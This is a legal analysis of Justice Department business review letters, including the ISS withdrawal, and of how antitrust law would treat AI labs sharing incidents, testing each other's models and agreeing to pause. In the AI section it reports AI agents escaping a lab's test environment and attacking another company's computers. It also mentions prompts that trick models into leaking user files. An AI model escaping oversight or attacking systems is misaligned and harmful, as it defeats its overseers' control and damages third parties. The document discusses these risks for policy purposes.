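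## When has the Division refused, hedged or taken a letter back?

Most of the letters the Division publishes are favourable. In all fourteen letters from 2008 to 2012 in the Department of Justice's digest, the Division says it has no present intention to challenge the plan. The letters cover different industries, with subjects ranging from a patent pool for radio tags to a certificate for film producers.

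The published letters can make the Division seem more favourable to companies' plans than it is, because the public never sees the requests that companies withdraw or the plans that their lawyers advise them not to submit. Suppose twenty groups of companies consider requesting a letter. Eight drop the idea on their lawyers' advice. The other twelve file, but four of them withdraw. If the Division then answers seven favourably and one unfavourably, the public sees a success rate of seven in eight, although only seven of the twenty plans succeeded.

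Letters that openly threaten a lawsuit are very hard to find, and none of the fourteen does so. The Division's staff prefer softer wording even when the answer is no. Older letters are harder to check because, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *How to Use the Digest of Business Reviews*, the Division did not routinely let the public inspect letters from before February 15, 1974, and its files for those years are incomplete, though the digests summarise every letter since 1968. The unfavourable answer to Holly Farms, the poultry company, dates from that period, and people probably know about it mainly because the company went to court.

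### Favourable answers with a gap

In November 2008, the Division gave Ivy Capital Group a favourable letter that left the Division's position on one market unsettled. Ivy wanted to bring commercial insurers together to offer policies of more than $250 million, which none of them could underwrite alone. The likely participants collected only about 5 percent of the premiums for such policies, and buyers would gain another option. The Division had no present intention to challenge the plan, at least for large policies.

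But the same insurers might also compete for smaller policies, and the Division did not know enough about what would stop them from cooperating on those too, so it gave no view on them. If the insurers later started comparing their quotes for $10 million policies, the letter would not cover this.

In 2009 the Division answered the Reliance Network, a group of regional trucking companies that wanted to compete with national carriers. The members would jointly set prices for customers with freight in several of their regions. A member that expanded into another's territory without consent might have to leave the network. Dividing territories is usually one of the worst things competitors can do, but these companies mostly worked in different regions and were unlikely to become significant rivals without the network.

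The Division had no present intention to challenge the network, but warned about what would happen if its members became competitors. Suppose a trucking company in Ohio gets consent to expand into Indiana. It would then compete with the member already there, and the two could no longer safely set prices together. The companies would have followed their own rules, but the facts that made the plan acceptable would have changed.

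### A patent exchange too new to judge

In November 2012, Intellectual Property Exchange International (IPXI) asked the Division about a plan to sell patent licences on an exchange. A phone maker that wants to use a patented antenna normally negotiates with the patent owner in private, often without knowing what other phone makers pay. On the exchange, it would buy one "unit license right" for each phone. If it bought 100,000 rights and made only 80,000 phones, it could sell the 20,000 unused rights to another company.

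IPXI and the patent owner would jointly set the price and the number of rights for sale. IPXI would typically keep 20 percent of the revenue. It would offer the rights in three batches, with discounts on the first two to attract early buyers.

In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Response To Intellectual Property Exchange International, Inc.'s Request For Business Review Letter* (2013), William Baer, then head of the Division, described several possible benefits. IPXI would examine each set of patents before selling it, so buyers might not each have to pay for their own examination. Published prices would help companies plan their research and might show whether patent owners were keeping their promises to license on reasonable terms.

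Baer nevertheless declined to state the Division's intentions, because "we simply do not know enough" to rule out harm to competition. The main problem was that IPXI could not predict which patents it would sell or which markets they would affect. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Issues Business Review Letter to Intellectual Property Exchange International* explains that the Division therefore could not do the "fact-intensive analysis" it needed.

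This mattered most when IPXI combined patents from several owners. Its rules required only that each patent be "reasonably relevant or beneficial" to the product. Patents on two competing circuit-board connectors would both pass that test, but the patent pools the Division had cleared before had safeguards to keep competing patents out. For pools that matched a published technical standard, IPXI did require an independent expert to confirm that each patent was essential, and Baer was more comfortable with those pools.

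He also doubted that buyers could avoid the exchange if they disliked its prices. In earlier pools, owners could still license their patents directly. IPXI would take an exclusive licence for each use, so a manufacturer couldn't go to the owner instead. For most pools, IPXI promised to license each owner's patents separately as well, but it would help set those prices too. If the pool cost $10 and one owner's patents cost $9, a manufacturer that needed only those patents would save just $1 by licensing them separately.

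Even without a pool, IPXI might sell licences for two rival technologies. Because it would set terms with both owners and earn a share of every sale, it could keep both prices high without the owners speaking to each other. Seven weeks after filing, IPXI promised not to list competing rights at the same time. Baer thought this promise would probably prevent the problem if it worked, but IPXI's staff would decide which technologies competed, and he wasn't confident they would always get it right.

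Information sharing worried Baer less, because he thought IPXI's rules should limit access to sensitive information. IPXI would bar patent owners from discussing prices or quantities with one another, and it would publish only combined sales figures more than a month old. But these rules could not solve the larger problem, which was that IPXI itself would help set all the prices, whether or not patent owners discussed them.

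IPXI received its answer 116 days after its request, slightly faster than VITA, IEEE, GSMA or Avanci. IPXI said the review took eight months, according to Mondo Visione's *U.S. Department Of Justice Concludes Eight-Month Review Of Intellectual Property Exchange International* (2013), so it presumably counted earlier discussions with the Division.

Readers also disagreed about what the answer meant. Perkins Coie's *DOJ Issues Rare Unfavorable Business Review Letter* (2013) treated it as a refusal, although the Division had not threatened to sue. IPXI's president, Gerard Pannekoek, thought it confirmed that his exchange was innovative and efficient, and said that IPXI would largely avoid the practices the Division considered risky. His claim about avoiding risky practices was fair for competing listings, which IPXI had already promised to exclude, but the Division had also questioned the exclusive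 licences, which were central to the plan.

IPXI had requested the letter to give its members certainty, but went ahead without it. The exchange closed in March 2015 because its licences had not attracted enough interest. Its most ambitious offering covered 194 patents that IPXI considered essential to a Wi-Fi standard. If IPXI had asked only about that offering and named the patents, the Division would have had something concrete to examine. Other companies with an unusual plan may also do better to ask about their first project than about the whole idea.

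### The 2015 IEEE letter five years later

A favourable letter can also lose value after the Division issues it. IEEE received one in February 2015 for its rules on injunctions and reasonable royalties. According to Essential Patent Blog, Renata Hesse, then the Division's acting head, said that the Department supported standards bodies' efforts to clarify their patent policies and that IEEE's update could help both patent owners and manufacturers. A lawyer defending similar rules elsewhere could quote Hesse's praise and omit the Department's disclaimer that it does not dictate such policies.

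In 2020 the Division, now under Delrahim, issued a supplement to its 2015 letter to IEEE. MLex reported that the Division called the 2015 analysis outdated and said that people had widely misconstrued the letter. These criticisms were about the Division's own reasoning and how others had used the letter, not about whether IEEE had kept its promises.

The supplement had reasonable arguments in its favor. In 2015 the Division had made a difficult prediction about whether lower royalties would discourage invention. Officials who stop believing such a prediction should probably say so, because other standards bodies may copy the policy. If lawyers were also presenting the letter as an endorsement, the Division had a good reason to correct them.

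But the Division could have repeated its 2015 disclaimer without criticising the analysis. The criticism gave the patent owners who had lost the argument in 2015 an official document to cite against a policy that IEEE had already adopted after a long consultation. An organisation that expects each new head of the Division to criticise earlier letters has less reason to request one.

### The letter withdrawn in August 2026

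The Division withdrew its 1987 letter to Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) on August 5, 2026. ISS is a proxy adviser, a company that recommends how pension funds, mutual funds and other large investors should vote at shareholder meetings. A fund that owns shares in thousands of companies can't easily study every candidate for director or every pay plan, so it pays ISS to do so.

ISS started in 1985 and asked the Division early on whether its business raised antitrust problems. Suppose the same ten pension funds own large stakes in three cement companies, and an adviser tells all ten to vote against any director who wants to build a new plant. All three companies stop expanding and the price of cement rises, even though the companies never speak to each other. Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Withdraws 1987 Business Review Letter Issued to ISS* (2026) describes this worry as a "hub-and-spoke conspiracy,"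 with the adviser as the hub connecting the companies through their shared investors.

According to Paul, Weiss, the Division had two reasons for its favourable answer in 1987. ISS would advise on corporate governance, such as the election of directors, but not on business operations. Its service would also help pension managers carry out their legal duties to the people whose money they managed. The Division reserved the right to sue if ISS's operations proved anticompetitive.

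#### Why the Division withdrew it

The Division gave two main reasons for the withdrawal in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Withdraws Business Review Letter Issued to Proxy Advisory Firm*. The first was that ISS now also sells consulting services to companies, which the Division said put its business in "direct conflict" with the letter. The second was that proxy advising was new in 1987, but ISS and its rival Glass Lewis now control more than 90 percent of the market.

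The Division's view of shareholder voting had also developed. In May 2025, in a case about coal production, it and the FTC told a federal court in Texas that antitrust law protects most shareholder advocacy on corporate governance, but not the use of shares in competing companies to encourage them all to cut output. The Division cited this position when it withdrew the letter.

The conflict between ISS's promise and its consulting is less clear than the Division's phrase "direct conflict" suggests. Later in the same announcement, the Division wrote only that the promise "may run contrary" to ISS's current business. The promise was also narrower than the Division's short quotation implies. Godoy reported for Reuters that ISS had promised not to advise on operations or business activities "such as the purchase, production or sale of goods or services". ISS now advises companies on executive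 pay and corporate governance, and neither is obviously advice of that kind.

Paul, Weiss lists consulting topics that better support the Division's argument, such as climate targets and checks on suppliers. A cement company that promises to cut its emissions may have to produce less, and one that checks its suppliers may change whom it buys from. If ISS gives such advice to several competitors, it comes much closer to the conduct it promised to avoid.

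However, the Division did not need to withdraw the letter to challenge the consulting, which it said the letter had never covered. By withdrawing it, the Division took back its stated intention about ISS's voting advice, which the letter did cover. Yet the Division also stressed that proxy advising is "not inherently problematic" and that investors can lawfully follow an adviser's recommendations.

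For voting advice, market concentration is therefore probably the more important reason. Market share was not one of the two reasons Paul, Weiss give for the 1987 letter, but it is relevant to the risk. A recommendation from an adviser with a tenth of the market reaches few of a cement company's shareholders, but if two advisers have almost all of the market, either can influence a large share of the votes at every cement company.

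#### ISS's response and the political pressure

An ISS spokesperson said that the company keeps a firewall between its voting advice and ISS-Corporate, the business that sells consulting, according to Paul, Weiss, citing Law360. A firewall can stop ISS from favouring consulting clients in its voting advice. It does less to address the Division's point about scope, because ISS would still be selling advice that the Division thinks it promised not to give.

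The withdrawal followed years of pressure on proxy advisers, mostly from Republican politicians who object to the advisers' support for environmental and social proposals. The FTC launched an antitrust investigation of ISS and Glass Lewis in November 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *Proxy Advisory Firms Under Siege* (2026). In December, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to examine the two companies. In July 2025, however, a federal appeals court had agreed with ISS that voting advice did not fall under the securities rules on soliciting votes.

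The title of Trump's order refers to "Foreign-Owned and Politically-Motivated Proxy Advisors", as Mondaq's *DOJ Withdraws Longstanding Business Review Letter Issued To Institutional Shareholder Services* notes. The Division also began its announcement by describing ISS as foreign-owned. Foreign ownership has no obvious bearing on whether a company's voting advice harms competition, so the description suggests that the Division was responding to the order as well as to its own antitrust concerns.

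The timing suggests the same conclusion. The Division raised concerns about competition among proxy advisers in comments to the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2020, but left the letter in place for six more years. It did not say when ISS began consulting or when the two companies' market share passed 90 percent, so outsiders can't tell how much of the decision came from changes at ISS and how much from changes in Washington.

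The Division withdrew the letter without suing ISS or accusing it of breaking the law. Gerking, Folio and George (2026), in *DOJ Withdraws 1987 ISS Business Review Letter, Thereby Signaling Continued Proxy-Advisor Scrutiny*, point out that the Division did not announce an investigation either, but had removed an obstacle to one. They also describe lawsuits in which Florida, Texas, Nebraska, Iowa and West Virginia accuse ISS of putting sustainability goals ahead of investors' returns. If ISS cites the 1987 letter in its defence, the states can now respond that it has been withdrawn.

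### What a holder can still rely on

Intelligize's *Return to Sender* calls ISS's letter "a piece of paper most public companies would envy". Paul, Weiss thinks a letter nearly forty years old may have offered minimal comfort. How much comfort the letter still offers depends on what has changed since the Division wrote it.

A company that changes its own conduct can lose the most, because the letter covers only the plan in its request. The safest response is to return to the Division before expanding the plan, as seven companies that run nuclear power plants did after forming the STARS Alliance. They received a letter in July 2012 for sharing staff, equipment and best practices, and a second in December for buying some goods and services together. A second letter, covering consulting, would have put ISS in a stronger position, although the Division might have refused to issue it.

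Companies have less control over changes in the market than over their own conduct. In the Reliance letter, the Division relied partly on the fact that no member or combination of members had more than 20 percent of any region. If a large rival went bankrupt and its customers moved to a Reliance member, that member could pass 20 percent without changing its plan. According to Mondaq's article, the Division may withdraw a letter if a company's practices evolve beyond those it described. That account is too reassuring for companies that have kept to their plan, because the Division also cited market concentration against ISS.

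The government's general guidance can change as well. The Division's letters to Ivy and STARS relied partly on the 20 percent safety zone in guidelines that the agencies have since withdrawn. Its 2009 letter to two hospital systems in Savannah, Georgia, that wanted to buy supplies together relied on a similar safety zone in the withdrawn healthcare statements. To qualify, the joint purchases had to cost less than 20 percent of each hospital system's revenue and make up less than 35 percent of the supplier's sales in the relevant market. The Division gave other reasons in all three letters, so the letters still have some value, but a lawyer can no longer cite the safety zones as current policy.

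The Division sometimes continues to rely on letters written under earlier administrations. When Baer considered IPXI's plan under President Obama, he cited five letters on patent pools from 1997 to 2008, written under Presidents Clinton and George W. Bush. In 2014 the Division still relied on its 2000 letter to the power companies. By contrast, the letters to IEEE and ISS involved subjects on which powerful groups disagreed, and the losing side kept pressing its case. Two examples can't establish a rule, but a letter on an uncontroversial technical subject seems likely to last longer.

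The Division can withdraw a letter quickly, since 28 CFR 50.6 does not require it to give the holder notice or a hearing. Gerking and colleagues warn that companies may get little or no notice. Courts are also unlikely to hold the Division to an old letter. The U.S. Department of Justice cites *Grinnell*, the du Pont case, a 1965 Supreme Court ruling involving a New Orleans contractors' association, and a 1974 case against Firestone to show that a stated intention is not a promise.

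A letter's most durable protection is probably the one against criminal charges. If the Division withdrew a letter and then prosecuted a company for conduct it had described and carried out while the letter stood, the Division would break its long record of restraint and frighten future applicants. A company that continues the conduct after the withdrawal can't expect the same restraint.

Jones Day writes in *DOJ Withdraws Antitrust Guidance for Proxy Advisory Industry*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, that a letter gives "some assurance" about legality. Whether that is enough depends largely on how easily the companies could stop cooperating. Two manufacturers that share safety warnings can stop the day the Division withdraws their letter and lose little. They can't so easily undo a joint factory they have spent five years building, so they should be much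 more reluctant to start one on the strength of a letter alone.

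## Which AI safety collaborations resemble those already cleared?

As of 2025, no frontier lab appears to have requested a business review letter about safety. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, suggested that labs might fear the Division would decline to state its intentions and leave them more uncertain than before. He lists several ways labs could cooperate, such as sharing information about incidents, testing models, setting standards and pausing development. He doesn't compare these with the proposals in earlier letters, though labs have little other evidence of how the Division might answer.

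The earlier letters become less helpful as an agreement comes closer to deciding what each lab sells and when:

| Collaboration | Closest earlier letters | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing incidents and vulnerabilities | The electric-power programme and TruSTAR | The hazard is in the product that members sell |
| Testing one another's models | The securities firms' year-2000 tests | The testers compete with the company whose product they test |
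| Common tests and thresholds | GSMA and the escalator standard | A threshold can keep a model off the market |
| Pacing agreements | None is close | Labs agree to sell less, or to sell it later |

### Sharing incidents and vulnerabilities

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents escaped from the closed environment where OpenAI was testing them, and hundreds of them attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The law firm Holland & Knight, which analysed cooperation between AI labs in October 2026, calls this the first verifiable case of a major lab losing control of its own model during a structured evaluation.

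If OpenAI had privately told Anthropic and Google that day how the agents got out, so that they could check their own test environments for the same gap, the warning would have resembled the reports that companies planned to exchange through TruSTAR and the electric-power programme. It would have been technical and urgent, it would not have helped anyone set a price, and each lab could have decided for itself how to respond.

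After the incident, OpenAI paused some of its training and its work on a new model, Astra. If the private warning had included its plans to pause, the other labs would have learned that they could take longer to develop their own models without falling behind. The power companies promised not to disclose their future plans, and an information exchange between AI labs would need the same rule.

Labs would find the rule harder to follow, though. A power company can describe a flaw in its control software without revealing much about the electricity it will sell next year. An AI lab sells the model itself, and to explain why a model behaved dangerously, the lab may have to describe how it trained the model, which its rivals would want to know. The escalator makers, who also worked on a hazard in their own products, planned to have an independent consultant talk to each of them. Labs could similarly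 send full reports to an independent body, which would pass on only what the others need to protect themselves.

Anonymity would protect labs less than it protected TruSTAR's members, because so few companies train the most capable models. Equal access is also harder to arrange, because a criminal who joined the exchange could use a vulnerability before anyone fixed it. Publishing a list of security requirements and admitting any developer that meets them would deal with most of that problem.

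The labs already have an information-sharing agreement, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced for its members in March 2025. Felstead lists those members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. He found very few public details of how the agreement works, so outsiders can't check whether it meets the conditions in the Division's letters.

An information exchange also has to define a hazard narrowly. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) mentions a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together against Chinese actors who copy their models. Copying may well be a security problem, but it also threatens the labs' revenue. If the labs agreed on which suspicious customers to turn away, they would be organising a boycott.

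Some exchanges may not need a letter. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare, briefly suggests that the 2015 cybersecurity exemption may already cover some sharing of safety research. That seems most plausible for something like a prompt that tricks a model into leaking a user's files.

### Testing one another's models

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety evaluations on the other's publicly released models. One aim was to show that labs could work together on safety. The closest earlier letter is the one to the securities firms, which planned to test their vendors' software for year-2000 failures and exchange the results.

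The securities firms were customers of the companies they tested, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic compete with each other. But their models were already on sale, so each company could have learned much of the same information as an ordinary customer of the other. Neither needed to learn the other's plans, and each could decide for itself what to fix. An exercise like this seems fairly easy to defend.

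The safety benefit would be larger if labs tested models before release, because they could fix a dangerous flaw before it reached millions of people. In his Lawfare article, Felstead suggests the companies may have tested only public models because they feared attention from regulators. This is a guess, and both companies also had a commercial reason to keep unreleased models from a rival.

Suppose Lab A tests Lab B's next model in March and finds that it is no better at programming than the one B already sells. A had planned to rush out its own model in April at a low price. It now knows it can wait until July and charge more. The two labs have agreed only to a safety test, but their customers still get a worse deal. Felstead notes in a footnote to his 2025 paper that access to a rival's unreleased model might let a lab infer market-sensitive information.

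The power companies' programme avoided this risk by barring discussion of future product innovation, and the Division relied on that ban. Labs that inspect each other's unreleased models can't adopt the same ban. They could instead follow the approach of Avanci, which collects patent owners' confidential figures but keeps them from the other owners. An independent tester would examine lab B's model and report to B, and would warn lab A only if it found a hazard that also affected A's models. Alternatively, A could set up a closed team of its own testers, but they would still work for B's competitor and might later move to A's product team.

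Holland & Knight describes an option that involves even less cooperation, in which labs let outside evaluators work inside the company with access much like an employee's. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed this, and Anthropic has committed to it without waiting for other labs. Section 1 applies only to agreements, so a lab that hires an evaluator on its own has little to ask the Division about. But if the same evaluator also works inside rival labs, it must not pass one lab's plans to another.

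Labs that want to design tests together may get some protection from the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, which requires courts to judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason. Felstead thinks the Act would probably cover labs that jointly design and try out methods of red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave). The protection applies to companies "making or performing a contract", so labs with a signed agreement may be safer than labs that cooperate informally. The Act excludes exchanges of information about prices, costs or marketing that the venture doesn't reasonably need.

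### Common tests and release thresholds

Suppose one lab announces that its model helped with 5 percent of requests for dangerous biological information, and another announces 12 percent. If the labs used different questions, customers can't tell from these figures which model is safer. A common test would let them compare the models, and might lead labs to compete on safety.

Like the AI labs, the escalator makers wanted a standard way to measure a risk. The labs could also copy GSMA's rule that two groups must each approve a standard, with small developers, customers and outside scientists as the second group. In both the escalator and GSMA cases, though, the Division left the content of the future standard open, and it would probably do the same for an AI test that nobody had written yet.

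A release threshold goes further than a test because the labs agree on what each of them will not sell, such as any model scoring above 10 percent. A company can normally sell a product that doesn't follow an IEEE standard, even if few customers want it. The threshold is closer to the mobile operators' boycott of uncertified phones, which their testing body stopped requiring after the Division raised concerns.

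A threshold can also exclude competitors. *The “Safety” Cartel*, a newsletter article by aicentral, points out that a company that helps set a threshold can influence whether and when a rival's model clears it. For example, the labs might require every developer to monitor conversations for misuse. A lab that runs its model on its own servers can do this, but a developer that lets people download its model cannot, so it would fail the requirement even if its model were too weak to help anyone build a weapon. A rule based on how dangerous a model is would be fairer, but the largest labs might still write test questions that suit their own models.

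Agreements on safety can make products less safe if companies promise not to do better than the standard. *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, an article on the French technology site Clubic, describes a European case in which carmakers collaborated on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to go beyond the legal requirements. The European Commission fined them about a billion dollars. Roger Alford, a former senior official in the Antitrust Division, warned that AI labs could face similar accusations if they agreed not to deploy safety measures. A common standard should therefore be a minimum that any lab is free to exceed.

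The 1993 Act also helps somewhat here, because it extends rule of reason treatment to a standards development organisation "while engaged in a standards development activity." But this wording doesn't mention the companies on the organisation's committees. It also covers developing a standard, which is different from agreeing to withhold every product that fails it.

### Why pacing agreements are different

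In a pacing agreement, frontier labs agree to slow, pause or time the development or release of models. Amodei called for something like this in September 2026. According to Holland & Knight, labs in democratic countries might agree that a model with a certain dangerous ability must pass specific safety checks before anyone develops it further or releases it. They might also limit how much computing power they use for training, how they structure their training runs, or how far they use AI to improve AI.

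Labs that share warnings or test results can still choose their own release dates, but under a pacing agreement they decide those dates at least partly together. Suppose four labs each charge $20 a month and plan to release a better model in March, but agree to wait until September. Nobody raises a price, but every subscriber pays $120 for six months of the older model and can't switch to a newer one, because all four labs are waiting. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, September 2026) reports a similar complaint by paying subscribers of those companies. The subscribers accept that each company may slow down on its own.

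The agreement can also reduce innovation. A lab spends heavily on research partly because a rival might release something better first. If the rival has promised not to, the lab can spend less or put off a difficult project without losing customers.

None of the Division's letters on standards or hazards covers a plan like this. The closest is probably its letter to the Worker Rights Consortium, but the joint commitments in that plan governed only how companies bought and labelled college clothing. Each company could still sell as much clothing as it liked and introduce new designs whenever it wanted.

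Whether a pause violates Section 1 depends partly on how the labs arrange it. Felstead analyses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, who proposed in 2023 that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it, and other developers pause work on similar models. They resume only after someone has investigated the problem and the developers have put precautions in place. The scheme has four versions:

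| Version | What the labs do | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each lab decides alone, perhaps under public pressure | Little, if there is really no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | The labs sign a contract to pause when a model fails | Considerable, and a court may apply the per se rule |
| Mutual auditor | Each lab hires the same auditor and promises to pause if its own model or a rival's fails | An output restriction, but with an arguable case for the rule of reason |
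| Pausing requirement | The labs obey a law or regulation | None |

Felstead thinks that objective tests and an independent auditor might help justify the mutual auditor version, but its main weakness is the promise to pause when another lab's model fails. A lab that stops selling its own dangerous model is fixing a product, but it looks much more like a member of a cartel if it also stops working on a similar model that has passed every test because a rival's has failed.

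The boundary between a voluntary pause and an agreement can also be unclear. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. Felstead thinks OpenAI could probably stop competing on its own without violating Section 1, but assisting the project would presumably require the other company's agreement.

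### Can safety justify the restriction?

Labs would probably defend a pacing agreement by saying that competition forces them to rush. The National Society of Professional Engineers made a similar argument to the U.S. Supreme Court in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. According to LSD.law, which publishes case summaries for law students, the society didn't dispute that this harmed competition. It argued that competitive bidding would lead engineers to quote too little and then cut corners on the design, endangering the public.

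The Court rejected this defence. Under the rule of reason, a defendant can try to show that its agreement helps competition overall, but it can't argue that competition itself is dangerous. Congress chose competition when it passed the Sherman Act, and the judges would not reconsider that choice for one profession.

The usual argument for pacing has the same structure as the engineers' argument, which is a serious problem for the labs. If a lab says that it skips safety tests only because its rivals will otherwise release first, it is saying that competition makes its product dangerous. Persuading a court to apply the rule of reason instead of the per se rule would not be enough, because the engineers lost even under the rule of reason.

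The labs could try to distinguish their case from the engineers'. The engineers banned bidding on every project, including simple ones where a low price endangered nobody, whereas labs could limit a pause to models that fail a particular test. The Court also left room for professional rules that promote competition, but the labs would still have to explain how their pause does that, not just how it would make their models safer.

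### The carmakers' pollution controls

Government encouragement would not necessarily protect the labs either. In the 1960s, American carmakers were working together, with federal encouragement, on devices to reduce air pollution, according to Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy*. The Justice Department then sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had been "hindering and delaying" the devices through this cooperation since as early as 1953.

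The parties settled after eight months of negotiation, as the court explained in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association* (1969). The settlement was a consent decree, which a court can enforce as an order. According to ELR's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of the United States* (1981), a summary of a later ruling, the decree barred the companies from sharing confidential information about emission control technology and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators on safety and emission standards.

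The terms that replaced the original decree are especially relevant to pacing. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) barred the carmakers from agreeing to delay installing pollution devices or to restrain each other's decisions about when to install them. It allowed otherwise lawful joint research on the devices. So two carmakers could develop a better exhaust filter together, but each had to decide for itself when to install it. The companies could also make an agreement if they first submitted it to the government and the government consented in writing.

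The case has limited value as a precedent. The carmakers settled without a trial and admitted nothing, so no court decided whether they had delayed anything. Private plaintiffs later sued over the same conduct, but in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1973) they conceded that proof of any specific delay was not at issue. A consent decree also binds only its parties, so this one does not determine how a court should treat AI labs.

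The labs could also point out that the carmakers allegedly delayed a safety device, while a pacing agreement would delay a product to make it safer. That difference could matter to the Division when it decides whether to sue. But an agreement on safety measures can contain both kinds of delay. If one lab has a better filter for dangerous requests and agrees not to use it until the other labs have one, it is doing roughly what the government accused the carmakers of.

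### Could a short pause make a safer product possible?

The best argument for a pacing agreement is that it might increase the supply of AI. Clubic reported that David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Antitrust Division, argued on LinkedIn that agreements to prevent catastrophic risks raise output and help competition. He said these agreements are protected by the law on ancillary restraints, which are limits on competition that support a wider lawful project and are reasonably necessary to it.

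There is some precedent for treating a restriction on output this way. Felstead correctly cites *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a 1984 case about limits on televised college football, for the statement that output restrictions are among the "paradigmatic examples of restraints of trade." Holland & Knight attribute it to *Professional Engineers*. The source matters because the Supreme Court did not apply the per se rule to the television limits. Teams have to agree on some rules before they can play at all, so the Court applied the rule of reason, though it still found the limits illegal.

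A strong version of Lawrence's argument would start with four labs that jointly develop a test of whether a model will try to escape from its owner's computers. The test takes 30 days, and each lab promises not to release a new model until the test is finished. Without the promise, a lab that skipped the test would get to market a month earlier and win customers, so soon no lab would run it. If the labs keep the promise, banks and hospitals that would never have used an untested model start buying tested ones. The labs have restricted output for a month in order to sell more afterwards.

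This pause is much easier to defend under antitrust law than an agreement simply to slow down, because it serves a joint project, has a fixed length, and leaves each lab free to do whatever it likes once it has run the test. The labs could fairly compare it to the blanket licence in *Broadcast Music*, which songwriters could not have offered without agreeing on a price.

But if banks and hospitals want tested models, a lab can win their business by running the test alone and publishing the result, without needing its rivals to wait. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, similarly said that labs already have a strong incentive to fix their models, because people won't buy a dangerous product.

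If the danger falls mainly on people who don't buy the model, the labs have a better reason to act together. A customer may not pay extra to reduce the chance that someone else uses the same model to start an epidemic, so a careful lab could lose sales to a careless one. But the main benefit of the pause then goes to the general public, not to customers in the market where the labs compete. After *Professional Engineers*, a court may refuse to consider that benefit.

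Lawrence could reply that a catastrophe would harm the market too, because governments might shut down every model after a serious accident. Customers would then benefit from the pause, but a judge would have to weigh a definite cost against a very uncertain benefit. Suppose the pause costs customers $1 billion and an accident would cost them $200 billion. The pause is worthwhile for them if it reduces the chance of an accident by more than half a percentage point. Nobody currently knows how to measure whether a 30-day test reduces that chance by one percentage point or by a tenth of one.

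The labs would also have to show that nothing less restrictive would work. They could instead publish their test results and let customers decide, or ask an independent body to certify the models that pass. If certification would persuade most customers to avoid untested models, the promise to wait is probably unnecessary.

The argument might persuade a court to use the rule of reason, and it might persuade the Division not to sue over a short pause tied to a specific test. It is much less convincing as a defense of a promise to slow down until safety research catches up, because that promise has no end date and doesn't depend on whether a particular model is dangerous. John Bergmayer, a lawyer at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, suggested that labs should have talked about developing safety protocols together, with slower releases as a consequence. This is good advice if the labs really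 have a joint protocol, but a plaintiff can still show that they agreed to sell less if they only change the wording.

### Where the analyses draw the line

Felstead's paper and his Lawfare article mostly make the same case, so they are not two independent opinions. In both, he thinks courts would probably uphold most safety collaborations under the rule of reason, though he sees pauses as the hard case. He worries more that labs will be too nervous to cooperate. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks labs have more room for collective safety work than people assume.

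In the 2025 paper, Felstead separates the four versions of pausing and considers whether an auditor might help. In the later Lawfare article, he treats a coordinated pause as a single arrangement that courts could "readily" see as an output restriction, although he adds that it might be the most useful safety measure available. He is also a little less enthusiastic about business review letters in the article, calling them a "more onerous" alternative to general guidance.

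Holland & Knight first ask whether competitors need to coordinate at all. They see no need when a lab invites evaluators into its own offices, but think shared capability checkpoints draw antitrust scrutiny. They doubt that any safety justification would protect labs that agree purely to restrict output. They contrast an agreement to slow down collectively with one to invest together in safety research while each lab sets its own timetable.

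Felstead and Holland & Knight disagree partly because they examine different plans. Felstead mainly discusses pauses that begin when a model fails a test. Holland & Knight, writing after Amodei's essay, also consider limits on computing power and on the use of AI to improve AI. Those limits could hold back a model that has passed every test, so it is harder to argue that they only keep a dangerous product off the market.

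They agree that the 1993 Act gives only partial protection. Felstead points out that it excludes agreements restricting the marketing or distribution of a product. He would like Congress to amend it to allow short, reviewable pauses in response to specific dangers, which suggests that he doesn't expect the existing law to protect such pauses reliably.

### An incident exchange with two additions

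Suppose four frontier labs ask the Division about an incident exchange run by an independent nonprofit. When a lab finds a way around its own safeguards, it sends the nonprofit a full report. The nonprofit's engineers remove anything about prices, customers, training methods and unreleased models, then send the other labs a warning that describes the attack and a possible fix. Any developer that meets the nonprofit's security requirements can join, and each member decides alone how to respond to a warning.

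This plan meets the main conditions in the letters on security information. Its weakest point is that it has so few members that they may be able to guess which lab had the problem. But Lab D can't work out what Lab C will charge or sell next year from knowing that C had a faulty filter last week. If the Division believed that the nonprofit would edit the reports properly, the labs would have a good chance of a favourable answer.

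#### Adding release dates

The nonprofit then asks the labs to share the planned release date of every new model, so that members know when to expect new vulnerabilities. Each lab can see the others' dates on a shared calendar, but none has promised to change its own.

A shared calendar of release dates breaks the condition that members don't learn their rivals' future plans. Suppose Lab C plans to release a model in July, mainly because it expects Lab D to release one in August. C then sees on the calendar that D has moved its date to November. C can now wait until October, spend less on overtime and keep selling its old model. Sharing the dates doesn't make anyone safer, because an engineer can fix a vulnerability without knowing when a competitor's next model comes out.

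The labs could easily fix this version. If the nonprofit needs the dates to plan its staffing, each lab can give them only to the nonprofit. Avanci's employees handle patent owners' confidential figures in much the same way.

#### Adding a veto

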